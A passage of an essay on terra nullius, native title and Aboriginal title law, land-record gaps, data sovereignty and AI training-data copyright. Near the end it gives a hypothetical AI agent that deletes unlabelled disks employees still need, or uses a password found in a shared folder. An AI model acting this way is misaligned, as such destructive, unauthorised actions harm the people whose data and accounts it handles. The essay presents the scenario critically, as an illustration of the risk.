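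This explains why the judges declined to rule on sovereignty, but it does not make the theory of acquisition any sounder. Brennan still had to say how Britain acquired the country, because English law attached different consequences to settlement and conquest. His explanation requires that Aboriginal peoples had no political society in the relevant sense, yet he also held that their laws and customs determine who has native title and what it includes. It is difficult to see how a people could have laws good enough to allocate a continent's land and still count as having no governing authority over it.

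Brennan's defenders can answer that he was describing what European states believed at the time, without agreeing with them. That is probably the best reading of his words, though it leaves British sovereignty depending on a mistake. Replacing the theory might change less than its critics hope. If Australian courts treated the country as conquered, Aboriginal law would have continued until the Crown changed it, but the Crown would still have had the power that matters most to native title holders, which is the power to end their title by granting the land to someone else.

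### Canada's answer

In *Tsilhqot'in Nation v British Columbia* (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada recognised the Tsilhqot'in people's title to about 1,700 square kilometres in the interior of the province, the first declaration of Aboriginal title in Canada. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin addressed terra nullius in one sentence. She defined it as the doctrine that no one owned the land before Europeans asserted sovereignty, and wrote that it "never applied in Canada, as confirmed by the Royal Proclamation of 1763".

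Pike (2022), in *The Canadian Legal Genealogy of Terra Nullius*, compares the Chief Justice's denial that Canada had followed the doctrine with a Law Society of British Columbia course, announced in 2022, which taught that newcomers had treated Canada as nobody's land. Canadian judges had mentioned terra nullius in only 17 decisions by then, the first in 1993, a year after *Mabo*. They had therefore only recently borrowed the term from Australia when the Chief Justice made the denial.

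Her sentence is mostly right about official policy in eastern Canada, since the Proclamation required the Crown to buy Indian land before settlers could have it. It is much less accurate about British Columbia, where colonial governments gave most of the province to settlers or kept it for the Crown without buying it. Judges have long disagreed about whether the Proclamation extended that far west.

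The province's Court of Appeal would have limited the Tsilhqot'in's title to particular sites that they had used intensively. The Union of British Columbia Indian Chiefs protested in a statement that this reduced title to small spots on the landscape and made the rest "suddenly terra nullius". The Supreme Court rejected the site-by-site test and accepted regular use of a whole territory for hunting, fishing and other purposes as a basis for title.

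John Borrows, an Anishinaabe legal scholar, made the main objection to McLachlin's sentence in *The Durability of Terra Nullius* (2015). She had written in the same paragraph that the Crown acquired radical title to all the land in the province when it asserted sovereignty. The Tsilhqot'in had neither ceded their country nor lost it in a war. If the Crown could acquire title underlying theirs just by announcing its sovereignty, Borrows argues, Canadian law was still treating their country as if it had no government. McLachlin's definition of terra nullius mentions only ownership, so her sentence can be true under that definition without answering his objection.

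Canadian judges have nevertheless questioned the Crown's position more openly than Australian ones. The legal scholar Hoehn points out that the Supreme Court has described Crown sovereignty as merely de facto (existing in practice) until a treaty reconciles it with the sovereignty that Aboriginal peoples already had. The Tsilhqot'in have no such treaty, so on that reasoning the Crown's sovereignty over their land is still only de facto.

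## What native title has required and delivered, 1993 to 2026

The *Mabo* ruling settled who held the Murray Islands, but every other Indigenous group in Australia still had to prove its own claim. The federal parliament set out how to do this in the Native Title Act of 1993. Parliament also used the Act to validate land grants that *Mabo* had put in doubt and to promise compensation to native title holders who had lost rights through them.

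### What claimants have to prove

Under section 223 of the Act, claimants must show that they have rights in the land under traditional laws and customs that they acknowledge and observe, and that these laws and customs connect them to the land. The common law must also be able to recognise the rights. Claimants do not need a deed. Elders give evidence, often on the land itself, and anthropologists and historians compare it with early colonial records. But the claimants bear the burden of proof, whereas the owner of registered freehold land only has to point to the register.

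Most claims end in agreement. The National Native Title Tribunal's *Statistics* (2026) lists 674 determinations up to 10 April, of which 532 were made by consent, 85 were unopposed and 57 followed a contested hearing. In 128 determinations, no native title was found to exist, but not all of these were lost claims, because some landholders apply for such a finding themselves, and in New South Wales Aboriginal land councils generally need one before they can sell land.

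The Federal Court was due to recognise the native title of the Western Yalanji people of Cape York, in far north Queensland, over 170,827 hectares on 14 August 2026, according to *Western Yalanji determination brings Cape York native title 'to the finish line'* (Torre, 2026), published the day before. The state and federal governments, the local council, pastoralists, mining interests and telecommunications companies had all agreed. The determination was to be the 34th under a single claim filed in December 2014, which its organisers had hoped to finish in five years.

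Governments agree to native title claims partly because they expect to lose at trial, so rulings in the few contested cases affect all the others. In *Native Title in the Twenty-First Century*, the legal scholar Sean Brennan (2026; not the *Mabo* judge) writes that the High Court entered a phase of "judicial retrenchment" about a decade after *Mabo*.

### Sharing land with a cattle station

A group may prove its connection to the land but have no native title because an earlier Crown grant extinguished it, or ended it in law. In *Fejo v Northern Territory* (1998), the High Court held that a grant of freehold extinguishes native title completely and permanently, even if the land later returns to the Crown.

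Pastoral leases, which let farmers graze stock on Crown land and covered about two-fifths of the continent, were harder to classify. In *Wik Peoples v Queensland* (1996), the High Court decided four to three that the leases in question had not necessarily extinguished native title. Parliament had created these leases for vast and remote areas, and the majority found no intention to let leaseholders shut out the people already living there. Some leaseholders had apparently never moved in. Both sets of rights could therefore exist on the same land, but the pastoralist's prevailed where they conflicted.

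Farmers and state governments protested that nobody now knew what a lease was worth. In 1997 Prime Minister John Howard held up a map on television that showed 78 per cent of Australia in brown, and warned that his opponents' policy could give Aboriginal people a veto over development there. Native title holders had a right to negotiate over mines and some other projects, but they had no veto, because a tribunal could let a project go ahead if the talks failed. Parliament narrowed the right to negotiate in 1998, and confirmed that many older grants and leases had ended native title.

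In *Western Australia v Ward* (2002), the High Court treated native title as a bundle of rights that the Crown could extinguish one at a time. The case concerned Miriuwung and Gajerrong country in the Kimberley, in north-western Australia. The judges held that pastoral leases there had ended the right to decide who could enter the land, while rights such as hunting and camping could survive. A right lost this way does not normally return when the pastoralist leaves, although Parliament has made exceptions for some land that claimants were occupying when they applied. The judges also found no native title right to minerals.

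This led to the difference between exclusive native title, whose holders can keep others out, and non-exclusive title, whose holders can use the land in particular ways alongside other people. Justice Michael McHugh, who dissented in *Ward*, thought the law was weighted against native title holders because their rights gave way whenever they conflicted with other people's rights.

### A petition from 1881

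The Yorta Yorta people claimed public land and waters along the Murray River, on the border of Victoria and New South Wales. Settlers had taken most of this country for sheep by the 1850s. The trial judge, Howard Olney, heard from about 200 witnesses and rejected the claim in 1998. He found, borrowing a phrase from *Mabo*, that the tide of history had washed away any real observance of traditional law.

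Olney gave great weight to the memoirs of Edward Curr, a squatter who had run sheep there in the 1840s, and less to what the Yorta Yorta had learned from their grandparents. He also relied on a petition that 42 Aboriginal people sent to the governor of New South Wales in 1881. They wrote that the government and settlers had taken all their land and that sheep had replaced the game, and they asked for some land to farm. Olney treated the petition as evidence that the petitioners no longer lived by their traditional laws, which helped defeat the Yorta Yorta claim.

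In *Yorta Yorta v Victoria* (2002), the High Court upheld the result by five votes to two. The leading judgment went as follows:

1. Native title rights come from the laws of a society that existed when the Crown became sovereign.
2. From that moment, only the new sovereign's law could create new rights in land.
3. The old rights last only as long as the society that gave them force. Its members must therefore have gone on acknowledging its laws and observing its customs, generation after generation, substantially without interruption.
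4. If they stopped, descendants who take up the customs again have made new rules, and the common law cannot recognise rights under those.

The judges allowed for some change and interruption, but because claimants must show continuity, the groups that suffered most have the weakest claims. Officials moved families onto missions, where managers often forbade ceremonies and languages, and governments took children away. The more thoroughly a state had done this, the better it could resist a claim. In *Bodney v Bennell* (2008), which concerned the Noongar people and the city of Perth, an appeal court held that white settlement could not excuse a break in observance.

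Courts test for continuity because native title in Australian law consists of older rights that have survived. Without some requirement of continuity, they would also find it hard to choose between groups that claim the same place. But a court could require continuity and still presume it, as Viscount Haldane did in *Amodu Tijani*. In 2008, the year he became chief justice of the High Court, Robert French suggested a similar presumption for groups that could show a present connection to the land. Governments would then have had to prove that continuity had been broken. Parliament has not adopted the presumption.

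Some groups have gained more by negotiating. Victoria gave the Yorta Yorta a role in managing public land in 2004, and the Noongar later agreed to give up native title in return for a settlement with Western Australia worth about A$1.3 billion.

In 2026 the Gunditjmara, whose ancestors built the eel traps in south-western Victoria, lost a native title claim on the issue of continuity. They already held native title further west, but the Federal Court ruled on 30 July that they had not proved it on the coast around Warrnambool. A neighbouring Aboriginal group, the Eastern Maar, opposed the claim, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court rejects Gunditjmara native title claim over Victorian coastal area* (2026). By the end of the case the Gunditjmara accepted that the Eastern Maar were the right people to hold the land, and asked only for rights to enter it and take its resources.

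The judge did not accept that the "tides of time" alone explained the gaps in the Gunditjmara evidence, because Eastern Maar witnesses gave persuasive evidence of their own connection to the same area. The objection to the *Yorta Yorta* test is weaker here, since both groups lived through the same settlement and were competing with each other.

### How much land, and where

In late 2025, exclusive native title covered 15.4 per cent of Australia and non-exclusive native title about 31 per cent, according to National Native Title Tribunal figures reported in *Indigenous 'ownership and control' figure vastly overstated* (Driver 2025). Together these make up the "nearly half" of the country that the federal Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, mentioned in 2026. The figure of 55 per cent that people also quote covers all land on which a court has made a determination, including places where it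 found no native title.

Driver was correcting a claim on Facebook that Aboriginal people owned or controlled 76.1 per cent of Australia, a figure close to Howard's. That figure included all land under a native title determination or claim, whatever the outcome. Exclusive native title and land that Indigenous people hold under other laws together cover roughly 30 per cent of the country. Native title does not exist over private freehold, apart from some that Aboriginal people own. Even holders of exclusive native title cannot sell their land, do not own the minerals beneath it, and often cannot prevent mining.

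The land is unevenly spread. According to the National Native Title Tribunal's *Native Title Determinations and Claimant Applications* (2025), determinations covered 88.2 per cent of Western Australia, 13.9 per cent of New South Wales, 12 per cent of Victoria and none of Tasmania on 1 April 2025. Other land rights schemes account for some of the difference. The main reason is probably that the south-east has far more freehold and that its Indigenous people lost their land first, which makes continuity harder to prove. Much of the land under exclusive native title is country that settlers had little interest in buying.

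### The price of a mine

Native title holders can seek compensation for many of the grants that have damaged or ended their rights since the Racial Discrimination Act of 1975, but generally not for earlier ones. The High Court first set out how to calculate it in *Northern Territory v Griffiths* (2019), a case about roads, buildings and other public works and grants in the small town of Timber Creek. The judges divided the loss into two parts:

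- Economic loss is the market value of the rights. The Ngaliwurru and Nungali peoples held non-exclusive rights, which the court valued at half the price of freehold. The trial judge had allowed 80 per cent and the first appeal court 65. At half, the land came to A$320,250, and interest added A$910,100.
- Cultural loss is the damage to people's spiritual connection with their country. A judge has to decide what sum the Australian community would consider fair. The High Court left the trial judge's award of A$1.3 million in place.

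The total was about A$2.5 million for 1.27 square kilometres. The judges treated scattered works in a town as damage to the whole of a large country, comparing them to holes punched in a painting.

In *Commonwealth v Yunupingu* (2025), the High Court held that native title is property, and that the constitutional duty to pay "just terms" for property applied to the Commonwealth when it governed the Northern Territory, between 1911 and 1978. The ruling made it possible to claim compensation for older losses there. Galarrwuy Yunupingu, who as a young man had interpreted for the Yolngu in *Milirrpum*, had sought compensation for the Gumatj clan over the same bauxite mining. He died two years before the ruling. The judges rejected the Commonwealth's argument that, because the Crown could always end native title by granting the land to someone else, ending it took nothing that the holders had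 been entitled to keep. They did not set a sum, and the duty to pay just terms does not bind the states, where most of the dispossession happened.

The largest award so far went to the Yindjibarndi people of the Pilbara, an iron-mining region in Western Australia. They filed a native title claim in July 2003, and the Federal Court of Australia recognised their title in November 2017. While they waited, the state granted leases and licences on their country to companies in the Fortescue mining group, which began digging at its Solomon Hub in 2012 after failing to reach agreement with the corporation that represents the Yindjibarndi. The court's *Yindjibarndi Ngurra Aboriginal Corporation RNTBC v State of Western Australia (No 2)* (2026), a summary issued with the judgment of 12 May, reports that the corporation sought more than A$800 million for economic loss and A$1 billion for cultural loss.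 Fortescue offered at most A$95,197 for economic loss and about A$8 million for cultural loss.

The claimants based the economic figure on the ore, contending that miners in the Pilbara typically agree to pay traditional owners a royalty of about 0.5 per cent. Justice Stephen Burley held that such agreements could not be used to value native title under the Act, and that the right measure was the freehold price of the land, most of it grazing country. He valued exclusive rights at the full freehold price and non-exclusive rights at half, with deductions because the title will revive when the leases end. He expected the total to be about A$100,000.

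Burley awarded A$150 million for cultural loss. He had visited the mine and heard evidence on Yindjibarndi country. He found that the mine had destroyed well over 100 sites and that, in Yindjibarndi belief, the spirits of the ancestors who lived there had fled and were homeless. People might not get back onto the land until 2100. One witness, Middleton Cheedy, described watching trains up to 2.4 kilometres long carry his country to the coast.

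The judge compared the award with two others, including one from earlier in 2026 for land around the McArthur River mine in the Northern Territory.

| Case | Area (km²) | Cultural loss | Per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timber Creek (2019) | 1.27 | A$1.3 million | A$1.02 million |
| McArthur River (2026) | 130.7 | A$60 million, less A$6 million for an existing agreement | A$0.46 million before the deduction |
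| Yindjibarndi (2026) | 563, of which the mine takes up 135 | A$150 million | A$0.27 million |

At the Timber Creek rate, the Yindjibarndi would have received about A$576 million, which Burley thought excessive. He used the comparison only as a rough check. Most of the claimed area lies outside the mine, where the damage is less severe. If the whole award were for the mine, it would be A$1.1 million per square kilometre, close to the Timber Creek rate.

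The court put economic loss at only about A$100,000, although the mine has earned enormous sums for Fortescue and the state. The legal reason is that the Crown owns the iron. But a company that reaches an agreement may pay royalties for decades, while one that mines without one owes the land's value as pasture plus whatever a judge allows for cultural loss. If the claimants' royalty figures were roughly right (Burley found them unproven), even a record award could cost the company less than an agreement would have.

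The Yindjibarndi, the state government and Fortescue have all appealed. Burton (2026) reported on 26 August, in *Australian Indigenous group appeals compensation ruling over Fortescue’s mining impact*, that the Yindjibarndi want a larger sum. The state government supported compensation but wanted the law clarified for future negotiations, according to Xinhua's *West Australian gov't to appeal Aboriginal compensation ruling against mining giant Fortescue* (2026). Fortescue appealed last, in September (McNamara, 2026, *Fortescue third to appeal against Federal Court’s native title compensation ruling*). The Federal Court of Australia was still updating its public file on the Yindjibarndi appeal on 4 December.

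How courts value cultural loss will affect how much governments have to pay. The National Native Title Council's *Landmark new ALRC report exposes Traditional Owners have been shortchanged* (2026) puts the compensation owed across Australia at tens of billions of dollars. The council represents native title holders and has an interest in a high figure, but nobody can reliably estimate the total until the appeal courts decide how to value cultural loss over large areas.

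### Forty gigalitres a year

Native title holders won a different kind of case, over groundwater, in August 2026. The Northern Territory government had given a company, Fortune Agribusiness, a free licence to pump 40 gigalitres of groundwater a year for 30 years at Singleton Station, north of Alice Springs, to grow fruit and vegetables in the desert. The Mpwerempwer Aboriginal Corporation, which represents the native title holders, feared the pumping would harm at least 40 sacred sites that depend on the groundwater. Two Territory courts had earlier ruled against the corporation.

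On 5 August the High Court quashed the licence. NITV's *These Traditional Owners just had a big win for water and culture* (2026) gives two reasons. The minister who decided the matter had not addressed whether special circumstances justified so long a term, and the corporation had not been told of the proposed conditions or given a chance to comment on them. The ruling obliges the government to listen before it decides, but the application goes back to the Territory's decision-makers, who could still grant a licence.

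The Australian Law Reform Commission, a government advisory body, proposed wider changes in June 2026 after a two-year review of how governments approve development on native title land. Tony McAvoy, who led the review with Justice Mordy Bromberg, said the commission had consistently heard that the system failed to protect native title, according to QLS Proctor's *Native title regime unfair, inefficient, discriminatory* (2026). Companies and governments also need a workable system, because a project can lose its licence years later if the approval process was faulty, as Fortune Agribusiness did. Rowland stressed that the report was advice to the government, not government policy.

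### A fishing village under registered land

Australian freeholders are safe from native title claims because a grant of freehold ends native title. In Canada, such a grant may not end Aboriginal title, and a British Columbia judge had to decide how the two interact in *Cowichan Tribes v Canada* (2025).

The Cowichan live mainly on Vancouver Island. In summer their ancestors crossed the strait to fish for salmon from Tl'uqtinus, a large village on the Fraser River in what is now Richmond. Colonial officials had committed to reserving the village for them, but the Crown sold the land to others, mostly between 1871 and 1914. Richard Moody, the official who should have completed the reserve, secretly bought part of the land for himself.

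After a trial of more than 500 days, Justice Barbara Young declared in August 2025 that the Cowichan held Aboriginal title to about 800 acres. Canadian claimants must prove that their ancestors occupied the land sufficiently and exclusively when the Crown asserted sovereignty, which in British Columbia was in 1846, but not that they have observed the same laws ever since. The Cowichan could therefore succeed even though they had been off the land for well over a century. In Australia, the freehold grants alone would have defeated their claim.

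Young held that the province had never had the constitutional power to extinguish Aboriginal title, so its land grants had not extinguished it. She also held that the province's Torrens-style title register did not override this older right. She declared most of the titles held by the city and the federal government in the area invalid, but suspended that declaration for 18 months. She did not cancel private owners' titles, which the Cowichan had not asked her to do. She ordered the province to negotiate with the Cowichan over how to reconcile those titles with Aboriginal title.

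Richmond wrote to more than a hundred owners that the ruling might compromise their titles, and one large owner reported that a lender had refused it finance. The owners had bought from registered owners and had no reason to investigate events at a fishing village in the 1870s. The Cowichan replied that they had deliberately not sued private owners and wanted to deal with the governments that had sold the land. That is a fair account of the lawsuit, but it may not reassure an owner who needs a mortgage soon.

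The city, the province and the federal government appealed, and two neighbouring First Nations, the Musqueam and the Tsawwassen, oppose the Cowichan title. In December 2025 New Brunswick's Court of Appeal ruled differently in another case. It held that a First Nation could not obtain a declaration of title over privately owned land but could seek compensation from the Crown.

Australia and Canada have placed the losses from the Crown's old land grants on different people. In Australia they fall on native title holders, since every freehold grant stands and most losses before 1975 go uncompensated. In Richmond some have fallen, at least for now, on owners who did nothing wrong. A government that sold land it had not acquired could pay for the mistake itself, by compensating the Indigenous owners or buying out current owners who are willing to sell. The New Brunswick approach would compensate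 the Cowichan and leave the owners in Richmond undisturbed, but the Cowichan would then receive money for a village they want to return to.

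## Unrecorded claims in land maps, training data and AI agents

The owners in Richmond could check the land register before they bought, but it did not show the Cowichan claim. Land records have similar gaps across most of the world. Formal documents cover the rights to only 35 per cent of the world's land, according to *New global report highlights slow progress in expanding secure land tenure* (2026), a summary by the UN's food agency, FAO, of its study with two partners.

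Software now does some of the searching that colonial officials did by hand. Planners use satellite maps to find land for crops and forests, and AI developers collect text and pictures from the web to train their models. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, work with files and accounts that belong to many people. A program that checks only formal records could treat something as free to take because the people who hold it have no recorded title.

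### How much land the records miss

According to the FAO, Indigenous peoples, herders and others with customary tenure occupy 5.5 billion hectares, or 42 per cent of the world's land. They have clear ownership rights to about one billion hectares, or 8 per cent of the world's land. In sub-Saharan Africa they hold 73 per cent of the land, and governments formally recognise 1 per cent as theirs.

Most of this unrecognised African land is recorded as state property rather than left blank, much as it was under the colonial vacant-land rules. Worldwide, states legally own more than 64 per cent of all land, including some customary land, while the study counts only about 10 per cent as "unknown". A company looking for the owner of a customary pasture may therefore easily find a government that is listed as the owner and willing to lease it.

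The figures for forests are similar. Rights and Resources Initiative's *Running Out of Time* (2026) covers 61 countries with 91 per cent of the world's forests, and finds that communities have legally recognised rights to 16 per cent of the forest there. That area grew from about 517 million hectares in 2017 to 614 million in 2025, according to the organisation's press release, *New Analysis Finds World is Running Out of Time* (2026). The organisation calculates that governments would have to recognise community rights to at least another 97 million hectares a year to meet the goal of ending deforestation by 2030. That is about the same as the total increase from 2017 to 2025.

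Some of the delay comes from governments not carrying out laws they already have. In an earlier review of 73 countries, the Rights and Resources Initiative estimated that carrying out those laws alone could add 260 million hectares to community land.

Nobody can measure unrecognised land as exactly as recognised land, because only recognised land has official records. The Rights and Resources Initiative also has an interest in a high figure, because it campaigns for community land rights. But the FAO, whose members are governments, reports a similar gap, so there is little doubt that the gap exists.

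### Land that looks available from space

In 2010 Cai, Zhang and Wang estimated that 320 to 1,411 million hectares of land worldwide could be available for biofuel crops. They combined data on soil, slope and climate with a satellite map of land cover. Their highest figure included grassland and savanna, although they recognised that people might be grazing animals there.

In *Downgrading Recent Estimates of Land Available for Biofuel Production*, Fritz, See and colleagues checked the result against photographs. In autumn 2011, their volunteers, mostly specialists and graduate students in satellite mapping, looked at about 18,000 squares of the map on Google Earth. Each square was a kilometre wide and covered 100 hectares. Nearly two-thirds of farms in Ethiopia are smaller than one hectare, so a single square can contain dozens of farms that the map doesn't show.

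The volunteers found forests and intensively farmed fields on land that the map showed as available. The lowest estimate of available land, 320 million hectares, fell to 98 million when the researchers removed squares with the wrong kind of land cover, and to 34 million when they also allowed for visible human use. After they corrected for the volunteers' errors, the estimates ranged from 56 to 1,035 million hectares across all scenarios. IIASA (2013), the research institute behind the study, reported that the earlier map had classed most of India as available, although people farmed or lived on much of that land.

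The new figures were also rough. On test squares that experts had classified, the volunteers picked the right land cover only 66 to 76 per cent of the time, and a photograph could not rule out that nomadic herders used a stretch of grassland. By the time these figures came out, the biofuel lobby had already been quoting the top of the original range.

Missing a small farm is an error of fact, and sharper images will reduce it. The trouble in Ethiopia was different. Nalepa (2013), in *Land for agricultural development in the era of ‘land grabbing’*, examined land that the government had leased to investors or set aside for them. Officials called it marginal, barren or unused, and the national investment agency registered all its land as wasteland without inhabitants or users. Nalepa found that the land overlapped with national parks or supported herders. She could find no common criteria behind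 the labels, and concluded that officials applied them to land that was not in its most valuable use under the state's development plan. (The government's coordinates were also unreliable. Some plots ran over the border into South Sudan.)

Better satellites will not help herders if officials already know the herders are there but do not count grazing as land use. Similarly, the Yolngu claim in *Milirrpum* failed even though the judge knew about Yolngu law.

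Maps of where forests could regrow have raised similar complaints. Fesenmyer, Poor and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing critiques refines global estimates of reforestation potential for climate change mitigation*, reviewed 89 such maps and produced a more cautious one. It shows up to 195 million hectares, 71 to 92 per cent less than earlier global maps. Most of the reduction comes from a stricter definition of forest, which excludes savannas, and none from checking who holds the land. An estimated 98 million people live in the remaining area.

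Fesenmyer and colleagues wrote that a global map can never fully capture what local communities want, and they did not present this land as free to take. They offered several narrower versions of the map. One includes only countries with secure land tenure, which leaves 116 million hectares and 47 million people. But because this version includes or excludes whole countries, it gives little information about the position of any particular village. They also excluded cropland from their map, but do not list pasture among the exclusions.

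More recent maps rely on AI models that can trace individual fields, but some kinds of land use remain hard to detect. *GeoAI in resource-constrained environments* (2024) describes how hard it is to detect agroforestry, in which farmers grow crops among trees, on the land of the Dalem Tamblingan people in Bali. *Local vs. Global* (2024) found that the main global land-cover maps often contradicted one another in Kenya. *Farmland Extent and Visible Boundary Mapping from 1 m NAIP Imagery* (2026), a study of American farmland, reports that a fallow field may still look ambiguous.

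Map-makers have begun to warn users against inferring land rights from their data. *Fields of the Planet* (2026), a set of field boundaries for testing AI models, carries a notice that it has not been validated for deciding who owns a field. The study of American farmland advises against letting a model determine legal status without human review and authoritative records. That advice is sensible for farms in the United States, but in much of Africa it would return the decision to records that omit customary holders.

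### What a missing entry is worth

How much an official can infer from a missing entry depends on how complete the register is. Suppose a district has 100 parcels of land, and people hold 80 of them. The register lists 24 of the held parcels (30 per cent) and has no false entries. Of the 76 unlisted parcels, 56 have holders and 20 are free, so an unlisted parcel that a surveyor picks at random has about a 74 per cent chance of being held.

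If a register listed 95 per cent of the held parcels, only 24 parcels would be unlisted and 4 of those would have holders. The chance that an unlisted parcel had a holder would be about 17 per cent.

In general, let h be the share of parcels that people hold and c the share of those held parcels that the register lists. The probability that an unlisted parcel has a holder is:

h(1 − c) / [h(1 − c) + (1 − h)]

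When c is close to zero, the answer is close to h, so the surveyor learns almost nothing from the missing entry. Customary land in sub-Saharan Africa is close to this case. By the FAO's figures, a piece of land picked at random there has a 73 per cent chance of being customary land. If the government has not recognised it as customary land, the chance is 72/99, which is still about 73 per cent.

A nearly complete register can also mislead if the missing entries are all in one place. In a larger hypothetical district of 1,000 parcels, people hold 800 and the register lists 760 of those, again 95 per cent. Herders in the hills hold the other 40. The hills contain 50 parcels, none of them listed. Across the district, 17 per cent of unlisted parcels have holders, but in the hills 80 per cent do. An investor who wants one large block of unlisted land will probably choose the hills.

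### Who controls recorded knowledge

Indigenous organisations have made a related argument about data. *In Consideration of Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (Roberts and Montoya, 2023) defines Indigenous data sovereignty as the right of Indigenous peoples to own, control, access and possess data that come from them or concern their members, knowledge, customs or territories. The paper calls data mining a colonial practice and notes that people often compare it to a land grab. It also concedes that somebody has to produce data, whereas ore occurs naturally.

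A bigger difference is that copying doesn't take away the original. A family can no longer graze its animals on pasture that a company has fenced, but a community still has its songs after a company copies the recordings. The community may lose control over who profits from the songs, however, and if they were secret, nobody can make them secret again.

In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance set out the CARE principles of collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They respond to the older FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A database of plant medicines could meet every FAIR requirement even if the healers never agreed to share what they know. The CARE principles would require the healers' agreement, but developers can ignore these principles because they are not law.

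Communities are in a stronger position when they hold the data themselves. *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) describes how Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station, refused corporate offers for its language recordings and wrote its own licence for them. The Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which documents Indigenous languages in Canada, once demanded that an AI repository delete data that someone had improperly extracted from the project's site. But outsiders wrote much of what is available about Indigenous peoples. The copyright in an anthropologist's book normally belongs to the anthropologist or the publisher, no matter how much of the content came from village elders.

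Azin and colleagues found that software can often tell which texts contain Indigenous knowledge. With Inuit partners, they drew up nine categories, such as food systems and governance, and ran several language tools over 417 documents on the Canadian Arctic, about 31,000 pages. One tool picked out the names of communities, organisations, places and kinds of knowledge. An expert reviewed a fifth of its results and accepted 94.87 per cent of those. Another tool looked for sentences close in meaning to the categories. Three reviewers checked 105 of these and judged 82 useful to communities, though only 68 were in the right category.

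The reviewers examined only what the tools had found, so the scores do not show how much the tools missed. Knowledge the tools missed is like an unlisted parcel of land. The reviewers were researchers who work closely with Inuit communities, and the communities' own review is still to come. A third tool, based on a large language model, sometimes invented relationships or attributed them to the wrong source. Finding a passage about Inuit hunting does not establish who may give permission to use it, though it could at least tell a developer where to ask.

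### Refusing in a form that a machine can read

European copyright law puts the burden of objecting on the owner. Under a 2019 EU directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis to find patterns and other information) unless the owner reserves that right. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) gives the German version of the rule in English. If the work is online, the reservation must be machine-readable, so an owner who makes no reservation, or makes one in the wrong form, has in effect given permission. Research organisations have a separate exception, which owners cannot opt out of.

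The main test of the rule so far is a lawsuit by the photographer Robert Kneschke against LAION, a German non-profit that built a free dataset of 5.85 billion image-caption pairs. In 2021 LAION downloaded one of his pictures from a stock agency's website so that software could check whether the caption matched it. The agency's terms, written in English, forbade visitors to use "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" on the site.

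A Hamburg court rejected his claim in 2024 because the research exception applied. The court also considered the agency's terms machine-readable, although its decision did not depend on this, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *German regional court Landgericht of Hamburg paves the way* (2024).

In December 2025 the appeal court also ruled against Kneschke, though it disagreed with the lower court about the agency's terms. According to CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*, it accepted that the terms covered LAION's download. But it did not count the agency's refusal, which any English-speaking visitor could understand, because a program also had to be able to interpret the terms and automatically leave the picture alone. In the court's view, programs could not do that with ordinary prose in 2021.

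Refusals that machines can act on make practical sense, because a person who spent one second on each of LAION's 5.85 billion pairs would need about 185 years to get through them. A simple signal in a standard format lets owners refuse and developers comply with little effort. The appeal court's rule is harder to defend where no such signal exists or where owners have never heard of it, because the limits of somebody else's software then put them at a disadvantage.

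Those limits are shrinking. The appeal court judged the terms by the technology of 2021, and Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* doubts that a court would reach the same conclusion about a copy made in 2025, when language models could interpret ordinary prose. In 2024 a court in Amsterdam required a reservation that automated systems could detect and process in practice, but in October 2025 a Danish court accepted a policy on a public web page.

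Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. Six days later, Preiss reported that the judges were poised to refer the case to the EU's highest court (*Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, 2026). The judges are due to announce their decision on 17 December (Zeitgeistish, *Fotos für KI-Training*, 2026). A referral would probably delay a final answer by more than a year.

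The comparison with terra nullius is only partly apt here, because no judge doubted that Kneschke had rights in his picture, and copyright does not depend on registration. He lost the power to refuse one kind of use. Communities whose knowledge appears in other people's books are in a weaker position, because copyright law may give them no rights to reserve.

### An agent that deletes unused disks

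Suppose a company tells an AI agent to cut its computing bill by deleting storage that nobody needs. The agent finds 100 disks. Employees are supposed to label each disk with its owner's name, but in their hurry they have often not done so. They still need 80 of the disks and have labelled only 24 of those. If the agent deletes every unlabelled disk, it will destroy 56 that employees need and 20 that they don't, the same proportions as in the district with the poor register.

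One of the 56 disks contains measurements that a scientist opens once a year to write a report. The agent finds that the disk was last used eleven months ago and treats this as further evidence that nobody wants it. Officials in the Congo similarly treated fallow fields as evidence that nobody claimed the land.

This is an inference from the cases of land and copyright. The studies of satellite maps did not test AI agents, and the Hamburg courts considered a program that downloaded pictures, which is much simpler than an AI agent.

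An agent can check for an owner more easily than a colonial surveyor could. With almost no effort, it can search the company's records for the person who created a disk and send that person a message. But it can also do damage faster, since it can delete 76 disks in a few seconds, before anyone notices that something is wrong. If many companies use the same model, the same bad assumption may harm them all.

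An agent could misread permissions as well as ownership labels. Permissions are records a computer stores that determine which accounts can open or delete a file. An agent that finds a working password in a shared folder can use it to log in, but being able to log in doesn't show that the password's owner would agree.

Better inference about ownership would prevent only mistakes about ownership. Governor King granted away land that he believed belonged to Aboriginal people. An agent might likewise correctly identify a disk's owner and still delete the disk because doing so completes its task. A register of owners cannot prevent this, because the problem lies in the agent's goals.

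### Respecting boundaries

One proposal for making AI systems safe is to have them respect boundaries. The AI researcher Andrew Critch developed the idea in a series of essays beginning in 2022. He argued that standard theories of rational choice describe what each party wants but leave out where one party ends and another begins. His examples of boundaries include cell membranes, the walls of a house and national borders.

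Critch described a boundary as what separates the inside of a living system from its environment, and through which the two mainly influence each other. Some parts of the boundary, such as a person's eyes and ears, let influences in, and others, such as hands, let the inside act on the world. Persuading someone by talking uses the normal channel, while drugging him bypasses it. An AI that respected boundaries would act on people only through normal channels.

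This would rule out many harmful acts without anyone having to list them, but the AI must first locate the boundary. Skin and walls are easy to find, but to someone who only watched people come and go, the shared wells of Western Sahara would seem to have no boundary. Pastures present the same problem, especially where several tribes' routes cross.

A method that identifies boundaries by physical separation may also favour whoever builds a fence. A settler who encloses part of a common pasture creates a clear boundary. The herders' older boundary consisted of rules about who could graze there and when, and the fence makes it harder to see. To protect the herders, an AI would need to know the rules and the history as well as the physical layout. Critch's proposal gives a reason to care about boundaries but does not supply that knowledge.

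### Rules for things without a recorded owner

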